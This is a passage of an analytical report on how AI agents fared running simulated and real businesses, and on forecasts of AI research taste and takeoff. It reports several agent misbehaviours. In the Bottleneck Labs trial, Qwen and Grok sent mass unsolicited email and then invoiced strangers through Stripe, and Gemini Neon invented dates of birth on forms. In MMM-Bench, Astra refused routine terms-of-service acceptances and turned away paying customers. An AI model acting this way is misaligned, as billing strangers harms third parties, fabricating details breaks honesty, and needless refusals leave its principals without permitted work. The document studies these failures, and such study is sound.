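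Only three models finished any of their three runs with more money than they started with. In their best runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 ended with $12.6 million, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with $11.3 million and Claude Opus 4.8 with $2.4 million. Nine other models survived at least once but ended below $1 million, and four went bankrupt every time. Of the 48 runs, 25 ended in bankruptcy.

Runs of the same model turned out very differently. One of Fable 5's three companies went bankrupt around day 385, and two of Sol's around day 190. Chen and colleagues gave every run the same random seed, which fixes the simulator's random draws, so market luck should have been much the same each time. Most of the difference probably came from the agents' own choices, as small early variations compounded.

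An investor of the kind Patel has in mind might accept these results, since putting $1 million into each of Sol's three companies would have turned $3 million into $11.3 million despite the loss of two companies. But the same results would be a disaster for anyone who needed one particular company to survive.

A simple program with no AI beat every model, finishing with $15.8 million. It kept its prices fixed and sold to a single group of customers. Each day it spent $6,000 improving the product for that group and $750 advertising to it, and it stopped this spending whenever cash fell to $100,000. The comparison is unfair to the models, because Chen and colleagues tried 24 versions of the program on the same seed and reported the best. The program also advertised through the most effective channel from the start, which the models had to discover from sales data. Even so, its success shows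 that a company could do well in this market without brilliant management if it had the right plan and kept to it.

The software around a model and the competition it faced also affected its results. Fable 5 and Sol both did worse when they worked through their developers' own coding tools, Claude Code and Codex, where they took far fewer actions per simulated day. Claude Sonnet 4.6, an older model, did much better when the researchers removed the competitor. As with human executives, results therefore depend on more than the ability of whoever is in charge.

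### Replacing one chief executive at a time

*CEO Arena* (Yan, Huo et al., 2026) made eight models compete with one another in one market for 500 simulated days. Each ran a company with $500,000 in cash and $16,000 of stock. The models could all adapt to one another, whereas in CoffeeBench, a related simulation, the tested agent runs a coffee roaster among other agents of fixed types.

The researchers ran one line-up with all eight models and eight more in which a rule-based player replaced one model. Each line-up played in three markets with different random seeds, which produced 216 company results. This design measures the effect of a replacement more cleanly than studies of executives' sudden deaths can, because the replacement runs an identical company in the same market against the same seven rivals.

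The table shows how much each company's worth changed over the 500 days, in thousands of dollars. The last column gives the range across three runs of the market with the first seed, where each figure is an average over eight line-ups.

| Chief executive | Average result | Advantage over the rule-based player in the same seat | Range across repeated runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | +117 | +116 | +55 to +105 |
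| GPT-5.6 Sol | +98 | +132 | +17 to +87 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | +8 | +23 | −52 to +26 |
| Rule-based player | −47 | – | −62 to −50 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | −115 | +14 | −149 to −79 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | −120 | −53 | −153 to −97 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | −159 | −55 | −149 to −128 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | −314 | −327 | −318 to −176 |
| Doubao Seed 1.8 | −435 | −460 | −460 to −431 |

Two thirds of the companies lost value. Astra and Sol each beat the rule-based player from the same seat in all three markets, by about a quarter of the company's starting value. The results for the mid-ranked models are less certain. For example, DeepSeek V4 Flash was slightly ahead of the rule-based player across the three markets but $79,000 behind it in the repeated runs of the first market.

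These figures allow a rough variance decomposition like the ones for human executives. The eight models' average results have a standard deviation of about $190,000. Yan and colleagues also report how much each model's result changed when the rule-based player replaced one of its rivals, with five measurements for every pair. The spread of those changes implies that a single company's results under the same model have a standard deviation of about $97,000. The choice of model accounts for 190² / (190² + 97²), or about 79%, of the variance within a given market.

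That is far more than the share for chief executives of large American firms, which is probably below 15%. But all eight simulated companies started identical, so none of the variance could come from differences between firms or industries. The models also ranged from good to terrible, and a board would never have shortlisted the terrible ones. Among the three best models, the same calculation gives a share of about a third. A single company run by Astra would beat one run by Sol only about 56% of the time.

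Yan and colleagues also tested a chief executive that never changed anything. It finished $100,000 to $145,000 behind the rule-based player in the same seats, but ahead of two of the eight models, Claude Sonnet 5 and Doubao Seed 1.8. Making changes therefore did not by itself improve results.

When Sol took over from the rule-based player, the other seven companies together lost $221,000, more than Sol gained. The others gained $350,000 when Astra took over, apparently because they cut their spending. These effects varied widely between runs, and only four of the 56 effects of one model on another were larger than their own standard deviation. Still, if Sol does succeed partly by taking customers from weaker rivals, each copy of Sol would have less to gain in a market full of copies.

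### The same models in a different business

The argument for copying depends on ability carrying over to new settings. Andon Labs, a company that tests how well AI agents run businesses, had some of the same models run a simulated vending machine business for a year in *Vending-Bench 2*, starting with $500. GPT-6 Astra finished the year with an average of $15,515, Claude Opus 4.7 with $10,937 and GPT-5.6 Sol with $9,619. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could reach about $63,000, according to a summary of *Vending-Bench 2* by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress.

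Astra and Sol therefore did well in more than one simulation, but other models did not. Chen and colleagues report that Fable 5, which had the best run in CEO-Bench, ended the vending year with only about $5,700 on average. Opus 4.7 made almost twice as much from vending machines, but its best run in CEO-Bench finished with $71,000 of the original $1 million. The two tests may have given Fable 5 different amounts of time to reason, which could explain part of the reversal. Still, anyone choosing a model to copy into a hundred industries would want results from more than one industry.

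### Businesses with real customers

Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, or MMM-Bench, tested agents on real people rather than in a simulation, where a formula determines how many customers a company gets by advertising. Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Neon each started five businesses, with $1,000 per business. Faisal (2026) describes the rules in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*. The agents had bank accounts, a payment system, web hosting and email, and could start other agents to help them. They could not send unsolicited messages, had to deliver within 24 hours, and had to sell something that customers couldn't get just by asking a chatbot.

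All 15 businesses lost money:

| Model | Sales | Revenue | Average loss per business | Smallest and largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | $89 | $18 and $254 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $698 | $203 | $95 and $503 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128 | $256 | $130 and $311 |

These losses exclude computing costs, which Andon Labs did not publish. Fable's customers mostly bought same-day funeral programmes and reports that builders need for energy permits. Astra came first by spending very little. According to *AI开15家真公司77小时12单无一盈利* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, Astra had calculated that doing nothing would be the most profitable strategy, though Andon Labs attributed this conclusion more to pessimism than to data. Astra also read the 24-hour delivery rule so strictly that it turned away paying customers.

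Some of the difficulties had little to do with business ability. Astra refused to accept websites' terms of service on a business's behalf and asked for human help 21 times. Some sign-up forms required a date of birth, which Fable refused to invent and Neon invented twice. A human founder of average ability could have completed all these forms truthfully in minutes. Timaite and Castelle's point that people grant one another the standing to act applies quite literally here.

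An earlier trial had looser rules and a worse outcome. In Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), seven models each got $300, an unlocked computer and 72 hours to make as much money as they could. They attracted 11 genuine visitors and no customers. Together they spent about $360 of their $2,100 and used about $2,800 worth of computing. Almost all chose to stay idle for most of the 72 hours.

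When they had no customers, Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 and xAI's Grok 4.5 both sent large numbers of unsolicited emails until they reached their sending limits. Both then found that the payment company Stripe would email invoices for them, and began billing strangers. Qwen sent invoices for $12,350 before Bottleneck Labs stopped it and cancelled the invoices. Different companies trained the two models, so correlated failure isn't confined to copies of one model.

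Customers have tried to take advantage of AI agents that run physical shops. Anthropic let a version of Claude run a small shop in its San Francisco office in 2025, and it lost money, partly because employees talked it into selling tungsten cubes far below cost. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) describes how Wall Street Journal reporters persuaded a vending machine's AI agent to give away its entire stock. It also reports that a San Francisco shop was losing money under AI management in September 2026, so newer models have not ended the losses.

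### How much a 77-hour trial can show

Making a profit within 77 hours of having an idea may be hard for anyone. MMM-Bench compared the models only with one another, so it can't show whether human founders would have done better under the same rules. Most new businesses spend money before they earn any. Fable 5's best company in CEO-Bench was down to $626,000 on day 30, and if the simulation had ended then, it would have recorded a loss of more than a third. In another version of that test, Chen and colleagues told agents they had only 50 days, and every model they tried finished with less money than it started with.

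The 15 failures are also consistent with a fair chance of success. If each business had an 18% chance of making a profit, independently of the others, all 15 would still lose money about one time in twenty. For a single model with five businesses, each business could have a 45% chance of making a profit and all five would still lose money about as often. The true chances could be higher still, because the businesses could have failed for shared reasons. They all operated in the same few days of the Christmas season, and every sale came through Google's advertising.

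The ranking is even less certain than the overall result. Losses varied so widely between businesses run by the same model that the three averages would differ this much about one time in eight even if the models were equally good at limiting losses. The ranking also favors cautious models, so it is little evidence of which model is best at building a business.

Fable's lead in sales is harder to attribute to luck. If each of the 12 sales had been equally likely to go to any of the three models, one of them would have made 11 or more only about once in 7,000 trials. Faisal reports that Fable turned 1.7% of clicks on its advertisements into sales, compared with about 4% for a typical business run by people. At 4%, with the same average sale and no extra costs, its five businesses would have lost about $14 each instead of $203. That supports Andon Labs' view that the models are getting close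 to running a profitable business, at least before counting the cost of computing.

But breaking even on a few hundred dollars of funeral programmes is a much smaller achievement than dominating an industry. MMM-Bench is good evidence that leading models can't yet be relied on to start a profitable business in three days without help, though it provides almost no evidence about what they could build over five years.

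### Goals a computer can check

In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis with the company's model Claude, as the newsletter Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). Everyone who had tried to prove this conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers since 1859 had failed. The proof consisted of 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

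Alpöge guided the approach until, in his words, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). The proof is therefore joint work by an expert and an AI, but near the end the AI did more than the expert could have done.

Agents have also done well in a branch of research where they can measure their results. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues (2026) had AI agents at Anthropic look for ways to reduce ten faults in small open models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. This doesn't show that a typical attempt by an agent was better than the researchers' ideas. But only the best attempt matters here, because researchers can identify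 it by testing how much of a fault remains.

Both results fit the arithmetic of repeated attempts, in which the agent doesn't have to be reliable as long as the check is.

### Work that people have to judge

Many jobs have no such check. For *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own staff's work and graded the results by hand. None of the models met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees on any of the tasks. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% against that standard and Astra averaged 65%, although the two are roughly level on Epoch AI's index of benchmark results. Two Claude models reached the level of a contractor in analysing a data centre.

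On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble identifying the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. This preference limits how much running more copies can help, since the owner can't rely on the model to choose the best report. The employer's staff specialise in this kind of analysis, so they are unusually demanding judges, and a model could fall short of their standard and still be useful to most organisations.

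### Does ease of checking explain the pattern?

Agents have done much better at mathematics than at business tasks such as selling funeral programmes. This could be because a computer can't check a business plan the way it can check a proof, or because a business depends on other people's choices.

Ease of checking matters even when no real customers are involved. The models fell short on Epoch AI's tasks, which did not require anyone to buy anything. Most models also lost money in the two start-up simulations, where the customers were formulas. A company's cash was easy to measure, but a bad decision might not reduce it for weeks, and the agent couldn't go back and choose differently.

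The rule-based player's win in CEO-Bench supports this explanation. Its designers could run 24 complete versions of the company and keep the best, while each agent had only one attempt. With enough trial runs, a program with no intelligence beat models that can write sophisticated forecasts of their own cash flow. An agent allowed the same trial runs might have found an equally good plan or a better one. Outside a simulation, nobody can run a company 24 times and keep the best result.

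A goal is easily checked, as meant here, if an agent can test an attempt cheaply before committing to it and learn from the failures. Quick feedback alone is not enough. The agents in MMM-Bench could see at once whether anyone had bought something, but they had to pay for each click, and visitors who leave without buying rarely explain why.

The effect of depending on other people is harder to isolate. GPT-5.6 Sol came out ahead on average in all three simulations, but earned nothing in either of the real trials that Bottleneck Labs ran. The real trials had real customers, but they were also much shorter, lasting one and three days, while the simulated ones lasted a year or more. The shops are clearer evidence, because people there persuaded agents to act against the agents' own interests, which doesn't happen when an agent works on a mathematical problem.

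There are other possible reasons why AI did better on the proof than in business. People hear about the Riemann hypothesis because the attempt succeeded, and nobody has published a count of the famous problems on which AI has tried and failed, whereas the published results of the business trials include every run. Alpöge could also use his years of training in mathematics to steer Claude, while MMM-Bench allowed no human help. Finally, models are easiest to train on tasks that a computer can grade, so agents may be bad at business partly because they lack practice. If so, training in simulated markets could help, but only to the extent that the simulated customers behave like real ones.

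Comparing an agent's performance on different tasks within a single trial avoids most of these problems, because the model, budget and day are the same. In Bottleneck Labs' *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business*, Sol took over an existing iPhone app for 24 hours with $350 and instructions to grow the business. It made several sound changes to the app's code, and its engineering impressed the researchers. It then spent most of the day looking for a way to reach customers, but the number of users rose from 61 to 66 and no new revenue came in.

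## How forecasts of AI's impact use returns to talent

Forecasters pay particular attention to how well AI agents do AI research, because agents that do it well would help build more capable agents. To predict how fast agents could improve this way, forecasters need to estimate how much faster research goes with better researchers. Much of the difference between researchers seems to lie in research taste, the skill of choosing which experiments or ideas to pursue. *TastyBench*, an early attempt to measure research taste in language models, separates taste from engineering, which is the work of writing code and running the experiments.

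### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group best known for the scenario *AI 2027*, centres its forecast on taste. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) divides the automation of AI research into three stages. In the first, AI takes over all of a leading company's coding. In the second, AI's taste matches the best human researcher's, and the company no longer needs human researchers. In the third, AI keeps improving itself until it far surpasses people at virtually all intellectual tasks.

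The date at which the first stage ends depends mainly on how quickly AI is becoming able to complete longer coding tasks. Taste matters most after that. The model treats research effort as a product:

research effort = taste × rate of experiments

The rate of experiments depends on coding and on the computing power available for them, and more of one helps less when the other is scarce. Once AI does all the coding, computing power becomes the main constraint, and the best way left to speed up research is to choose better experiments. Doubling a laboratory's taste, meaning its skill at choosing experiments, doubles what it learns from each one.

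Research effort makes software more efficient, so developers get a more capable AI from the same computing power. A more capable AI has better research taste, which speeds up the next round of research. But researchers find the easiest improvements first, so each further gain takes more effort.

The forecasters compare these two forces by imagining that only taste improves, while coding and computing power stay fixed. Each doubling of research speed then requires taste to double, and the model's equations imply:

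length of the next doubling / length of the last = growth in difficulty while taste doubles / 2

In the median case, each doubling of taste takes 20% longer than the last, because improvements become 2.4 times harder to find while taste only doubles. If the first doubling took a year, five doublings would take 7.4 years. But in 38% of the simulations, each doubling is faster than the last, which the forecasters call a taste-only singularity. In 17%, each takes at most about 0.7 times as long as the last, as in the group's earlier model for *AI 2027*. At that rate, five doublings would take 2.8 years, and any number of further doublings would fit into the next seven months unless taste reached a limit.

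Progress doesn't stagnate in the other 62% of simulations, because the full model also lets computing power grow. With the same settings, the median simulation takes five years to get from automated coding to superintelligence. The forecasters warn that only some of the model's numbers come from data and the rest are intuitive guesses.

### The gap between the best and the median researcher

Three estimates determine whether the doublings speed up: how much more valuable the experiments the best researchers choose are than those the median researcher chooses, how quickly AI's taste improves, and how quickly ideas get harder to find.

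For the first, the model assumes that a researcher at the 99.9th percentile, about 3.1 standard deviations above the median, gets 3.7 times as much value from each experiment as the median researcher. It also assumes that each standard deviation multiplies taste by the same amount, which is 3.7^(1/3.1), or about 1.53. AI moves up the same scale as it becomes more capable, so a larger gap between human researchers also makes each step more valuable for AI.

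The table shows how the median case would change with a different gap, if AI still improved by the same number of standard deviations and ideas got harder to find at the same rate.

| Best researcher's taste relative to the median | Gain from one standard deviation | Length of each doubling relative to the last |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 25% | 2.6 |
| 3 times | 43% | 1.4 |
| 3.7 times | 53% | 1.2 |
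| 5.2 times | 70% | 1.0 |
| 8 times | 96% | 0.87 |

Whether AI research accelerates through taste alone can therefore depend on whether the best researchers are four or six times as good as the median one, and nobody has measured the gap precisely enough to tell which.

A survey of 12 people supports the shape of the scale. Their answers imply that a standard deviation is worth about as much between the 90th percentile and the top as between the median and the top. But 12 opinions are weak evidence, so it helps to compare the scale with data on actual papers. Among the physicists studied by Sinatra and colleagues, one standard deviation of *Q*, the lasting difference between scientists, multiplied citations per paper by about 1.6. A physicist 3.1 standard deviations above the median would therefore get about four times as many citations per paper as the median physicist, close to the model's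 3.7. This is only rough support, because *Q* may include reputation and field, and a much-cited paper needs more than a well-chosen experiment.

The gap would be far larger if it were measured by pay. Epoch AI's *The economics of superstar AI researchers* (2026) estimates that the best-paid researchers may earn over a hundred times as much as an average postdoctoral researcher in AI. It attributes most of this to Rosen's argument that small differences in ability can produce large differences in pay when markets are large. Suppose a laboratory can run ten large experiments at once, and a star gets insights from three of them while a very good researcher gets insights from two. Hiring more very good researchers produces the same two insights, so the laboratory will pay a great deal for the third. Stars may also know the results of expensive experiments that rival companies haven't run. An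 AI copy of a star researcher might therefore speed up research much less than the star's salary suggests. This is a good objection to forecasts based on pay, but it hardly affects a model that uses a gap of 3.7.

The assumption becomes much harder to defend above the human range. Under it, an AI nine standard deviations above the median would choose experiments about 50 times (3.7³) as well as the median researcher. Nobody has observed choices that good, and one critic of the model said he had no idea whether they were possible. The model slows the growth of taste near a limit, but data on people can't show where that limit is.

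Studies of people are even less informative about how quickly AI's taste improves. The physicists' *Q* showed no systematic rise during their careers, whereas the model assumes that AI's taste keeps rising with each new generation. Its designers estimated the rate from how quickly AI had moved through the human range on other measures. Human history is more useful for the third estimate, because people made nearly all the past improvements in AI software, and researchers can compare those improvements with the effort behind them.

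### Slow corporations

A thought experiment about imaginary companies addresses the same question without a formula. NormalCorp resembles a leading AI company of the near future. SlowCorp can use the same total amount of computing power, but it has only a fiftieth of the time (about a week if NormalCorp has a year), a fifth of the staff and nobody better than a median researcher.

The proponents guess that NormalCorp would need at most a tenth of its time to match what SlowCorp achieves. They then consider AutomatedCorp, which has 50 times as much time and 50 times as many workers as NormalCorp, all of them world-class researchers. They argue that if going from SlowCorp to NormalCorp speeds up progress at least tenfold, going from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp should too. Their best guess is 20-fold. Anyone who expects less has to explain why extra labour stops helping at roughly the level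 of today's companies.

Critics have given several explanations:

- **SlowCorp may do badly because its methods don't suit it.** Each of its researchers would have 625,000 advanced chips for a week, in an industry whose training runs take longer than that. A company that had always worked under those conditions would have developed other methods and lost less. The gain from going the other way could then be smaller too.
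- **More teams may have the same ideas.** A thousand research groups might find the same 20 insights 50 times over. The critic who raised this thought a tenfold speed-up more likely than a 20-fold one.
- **Returns may diminish.** A laboratory with unlimited time to think might already know the best experiment to run and still have to wait for the result.

The proponents reply to the second point that AutomatedCorp's researchers would also be faster. Even if a harsh penalty for parallel work meant that 50 times as many workers did only about five times as much (50^0.4), the 50-fold gain in speed would remain. On diminishing returns, they imagine aliens who think 50 times more slowly than people. By the same argument, the aliens would wrongly conclude that thinking at our speed would hardly help them. This is a fair reply to anyone who has no specific reason, such as a measured shortage of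 computing power, to think a limit is near.

The thought experiment changes time, staff numbers and talent together, so it can't show how much talent contributes. The AI Futures Model's figures suggest that talent contributes very little to SlowCorp's difficulties. The model treats a company's taste as the average of its researchers' taste. If NormalCorp employed researchers from the full human range, replacing them all with median researchers would reduce that average by only about 9%, but replacing them all with researchers at the 99.9th percentile would multiply it by 3.4. On those assumptions, the loss from SlowCorp's weaker staff is a very poor guide to the gain from AutomatedCorp's better staff.

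Averaging probably understates what SlowCorp would lose, since the best researchers often choose the direction for everyone else. But Ottinger and Voigtländer's study of monarchs gives a reason to doubt the symmetry between the harm from unusually low ability and the benefit of unusually high ability. Nearly all the damage came from the most inbred 30% of monarchs, so the size of the harm could not be used to estimate the benefit.

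### Measuring AI's research taste

Until 2026, forecasters had little direct evidence of AI's taste. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could tell which of two proposals for AI safety research experienced researchers preferred. A Claude model wrote the proposals, and ten researchers scored them, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The final test has 92 pairs of proposals in which one researcher was confident about both and gave them clearly different scores.

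Other researchers agreed with those choices an estimated 77% of the time. The best of 19 models, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, and none of the others clearly beat chance. Fable 5's score may partly reflect luck, because with so few pairs, the best of 19 models guessing independently would score at least 60% nearly half the time. However, Baig and colleagues found that Fable 5's score rose from 48% to 60% as it spent longer reasoning, and rose by as much when it scored one proposal at a time, which suggests that the result wasn't only luck.

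Sarah Wang reran the test on newer models in November 2026 and reported the results in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*. Two models scored near chance and Astra scored below it, so there was no sign that newer models had improved at this kind of judgment.

Some of the failures had little to do with taste. Reversing the order of the two proposals changed the models' estimates by up to 25 percentage points. The models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to. Removing the question raised accuracy by 17 points on the 18 pairs in which both proposals answered the same one.

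Researchers also find these judgments hard. Before discussion, and counting judgments regardless of confidence, they agreed with one another only 53% of the time. About a quarter of the disagreements came from different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would work in new situations. A model could therefore be right and still be scored as wrong on TASTE because it disagreed with the researchers.

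Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, avoided this difficulty by measuring results instead of agreement. They set eight problems in AI research, such as choosing training data, and gave each attempt up to 40 hours of computing on one advanced chip. The model or person being tested designed the experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate AI agent, the same one in every attempt, wrote the code. The researchers recruited 24 experts and compared each model with the best expert attempt at each problem. They defined taste as a saving in computing:

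taste relative to the expert = computing the expert needs to reach a score / computing the model needs to reach it

Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37) at about a thirtieth of the experts' average cost. A score of 2.3 means it typically matched the expert's result with less than half the computing. Leading models' scores on this measure had doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

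Jaffe and Sherburn put the faster trend into the AI Futures Model. In the version they used, this raised the probability of a taste-only singularity from 51% to 88% and moved the median date for superintelligence from mid-2030 to late 2028.

That calculation assumes the trend will last and eight short problems represent research at a leading company. The models' final scores, which don't account for the computing used, doubled every 14.6 months with no acceleration. Both trends can be right. Progress on a problem usually slows after the first few experiments, so a slightly better researcher may reach a rival's final score many hours earlier. But a forecaster who used the final scores would expect much slower growth in taste. The experts were also the best of only a few people on each problem, so beating them doesn't show that Opus 5.5 has better taste than the best researcher in the field.

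The two tests differ in much the same way as proofs and business plans. In TasteVal, the model was given a problem and saw the result of each experiment before designing the next. In TASTE, it had to judge the value of whole projects that nobody had run. A company that replaced all its researchers with AI would need the AI to do both well.

In *AI Takeoff*, ronbodkin (2026) uses a variant of the AI Futures Model to show how much this distinction could matter. The variant separates skill at finding small experiments whose gains hold up at large scale from skill at finding measures that reflect real usefulness. AI can practise the first skill because each large run gives clear feedback, but usefulness is harder to measure. If both skills improve by three standard deviations for each year of progress at the 2025 pace, the variant predicts that AI will start to outperform top experts at virtually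 all tasks in June 2027. The date moves to February 2029 if the second skill improves by only half a standard deviation. The slower rate is ronbodkin's assumption, but TASTE gives some reason to expect slower progress in the second skill.

### Inferring taste from the speed of progress

The AI Futures Project revised its forecasts several times in 2026, at first because of progress in coding. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated coding had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added estimates based on how much AI speeds up programmers and on AI companies' revenue, partly because nobody knows what length of coding task an AI must be able to complete before it can replace programmers.

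METR, which evaluates AI models, published *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026). It found that the date of automated coding could move from 2028 to 2049 depending on whether each doubling in the length of coding tasks gets easier. METR's simpler model doesn't treat taste as a separate skill. The model can predict when AI will automate research, but not how fast AI will improve afterwards.

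A larger revision came in November, after METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past (plausibly 1.3 to 3 times) and guessed that AI had caused about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, inferred that AI alone had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of this happening by November below 4%.

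They then kept only the simulations that matched the new estimate. In the median remaining simulation, AI had matched the taste of a median researcher by September 2026 and would match that of the best researcher by February 2027. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. All the forecasters now expect AI to make human researchers unnecessary in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down.

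This method estimates AI's taste from its supposed effects, much like judging a chief executive by the firm's profits. If something else sped up progress, the method could overestimate AI's taste. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* that more computing power for experiments is a likely cause of the faster progress. TasteVal and TASTE don't settle the matter, because AI's taste was better than experts' in the first test and close to guessing in the second. The case for an early date rests more on the observed speed of research than on either test.

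### When talent is no longer scarce

Even if AI matches the best researchers, each additional copy may be worth less than the one before. In *Genius on Demand* (2025), the economists Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb model two kinds of knowledge worker. Routine workers apply existing knowledge and become less certain as a question gets further from what people already know. Geniuses create new knowledge, which gets harder as that distance grows. When geniuses are scarce, society gains most by giving them questions at the edge of a field, because routine workers can guess fairly well at questions that fall between two known answers.

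If AI geniuses became cheap, they would also take on the questions that routine workers already answer tolerably well. In the model, human geniuses then specialise in the questions furthest from existing knowledge, and AI may eventually displace routine workers completely. The total gain could be enormous, but the millionth copy would add less than a rare genius achieves on the best available question. Sauvagnat and Schivardi's evidence is consistent with this, since losing an executive significantly harmed Italian firms only where replacements were scarce.

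Amodei made a related argument in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), an essay about the benefits of AI. He asks how much an extra unit of intelligence adds when other things are in short supply, and lists five limits:

- The outside world has its own speed, since cells grow and machines run only so fast.
- Some questions need data that nobody has collected.
- Some systems are too complex or chaotic for anyone to predict far ahead.
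- Laws, habits and people's unwillingness to change can block a good plan.
- Physical laws rule some things out.

Amodei nonetheless predicts that powerful AI could bring 50 to 100 years' worth of progress in biology and medicine within 5 to 10 years.

### Weak links

Economists describe such limits with weak-link models, in which the worst-performing part of a process holds back the rest. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones argued in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017) that essential tasks which are hard to improve may limit growth more than the tasks an economy does well. For a project whose steps must follow one another, the simplest version is:

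overall speed-up = 1 / (share of time AI can't shorten + remaining share / speed-up of the rest)

If AI does nine-tenths of the work 100 times faster and can't shorten the rest, the whole project goes 9.2 times as fast. Even an infinitely fast AI would raise this only to 10 times. If AI can't shorten half of the work, the project can go at most twice as fast, however intelligent the AI is. Amodei's forecast that AI will speed up biology tenfold therefore requires that AI be unable to shorten at most about a tenth of the time the work now takes.

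The AI Futures Model also contains a weak link, because even unlimited coding labour can't replace computing power for experiments. The model's 90% range for how much unlimited coding labour would speed up research is 2 to 201 times, so the forecasters are very uncertain about how strong this constraint is. A July 2026 report in Epoch AI's *The future of AI* argues that limits on doing research in parallel could delay a singularity even after AI has automated the research.

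Studies of people are better evidence for the general idea of a weak link than for any particular estimate of its effect. Evidence on European monarchs shows that a constraint, such as a strong parliament, can make talent almost irrelevant to one kind of result, but it can't tell us how much a shortage of chips limits an AI laboratory.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor apply the idea to the whole economy in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish between improving AI methods, building useful products and getting those products adopted. They argue that adoption takes decades because organisations have to change how they work. Factories gained little from electric motors until their owners redesigned the buildings and production lines around them.

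Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that greater ability would always let AI far outperform people. They expect AI to be little better than trained people at forecasting political events or persuading people to act against their own interests, because chance and other people's resistance limit what anyone can achieve. In effect, they claim that returns to talent flatten near the top of the human range for some tasks. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis shows that this is not true of mathematics, but it is little evidence about elections or persuasion.

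### Ways round a bottleneck

The main weakness of weak-link arithmetic is that it treats the share of time that AI can't shorten as fixed. Amodei expects the limits he describes to be strong at first and then loosen, though never disappear, as AI finds ways round them. For example, better laboratory models could replace some animal experiments, and smaller trials could be enough to show the benefits of more effective drugs. Such changes reduce the share that AI can't shorten, which raises the maximum speed-up.

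The AI Futures forecasters make a similar argument about computing power. With a vast supply of AI researchers, a company could shift to kinds of research that need more thought and fewer large experiments. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* leaves this shift out of its equations, and one of the forecasters gives it as a reason to expect faster progress than the model predicts. In a small example from TasteVal, Opus 5.5 couldn't make its chip faster, but it chose experiments that reached the same score in fewer hours of chip time.

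According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR reported in November that it saw no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns at Anthropic that would prevent further acceleration. So weak links had not yet stopped AI from speeding up research there, although a constraint can go unnoticed until everything around it speeds up.

AI research is also an unusually favourable case, because the company doing it controls most of the resources required. Tadepalli points out that many people who expect slow progress never denied that AI could automate AI research. They think that going from there to AI that outperforms experts in every field requires data from outside the laboratory. An AI learning to run hospitals or factories, for example, may have to wait for them to use it. A cleverer AI might need fewer examples, or learn from simulations, but the case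 of a human genius with no access to a hospital would tell us little about how few examples are enough.
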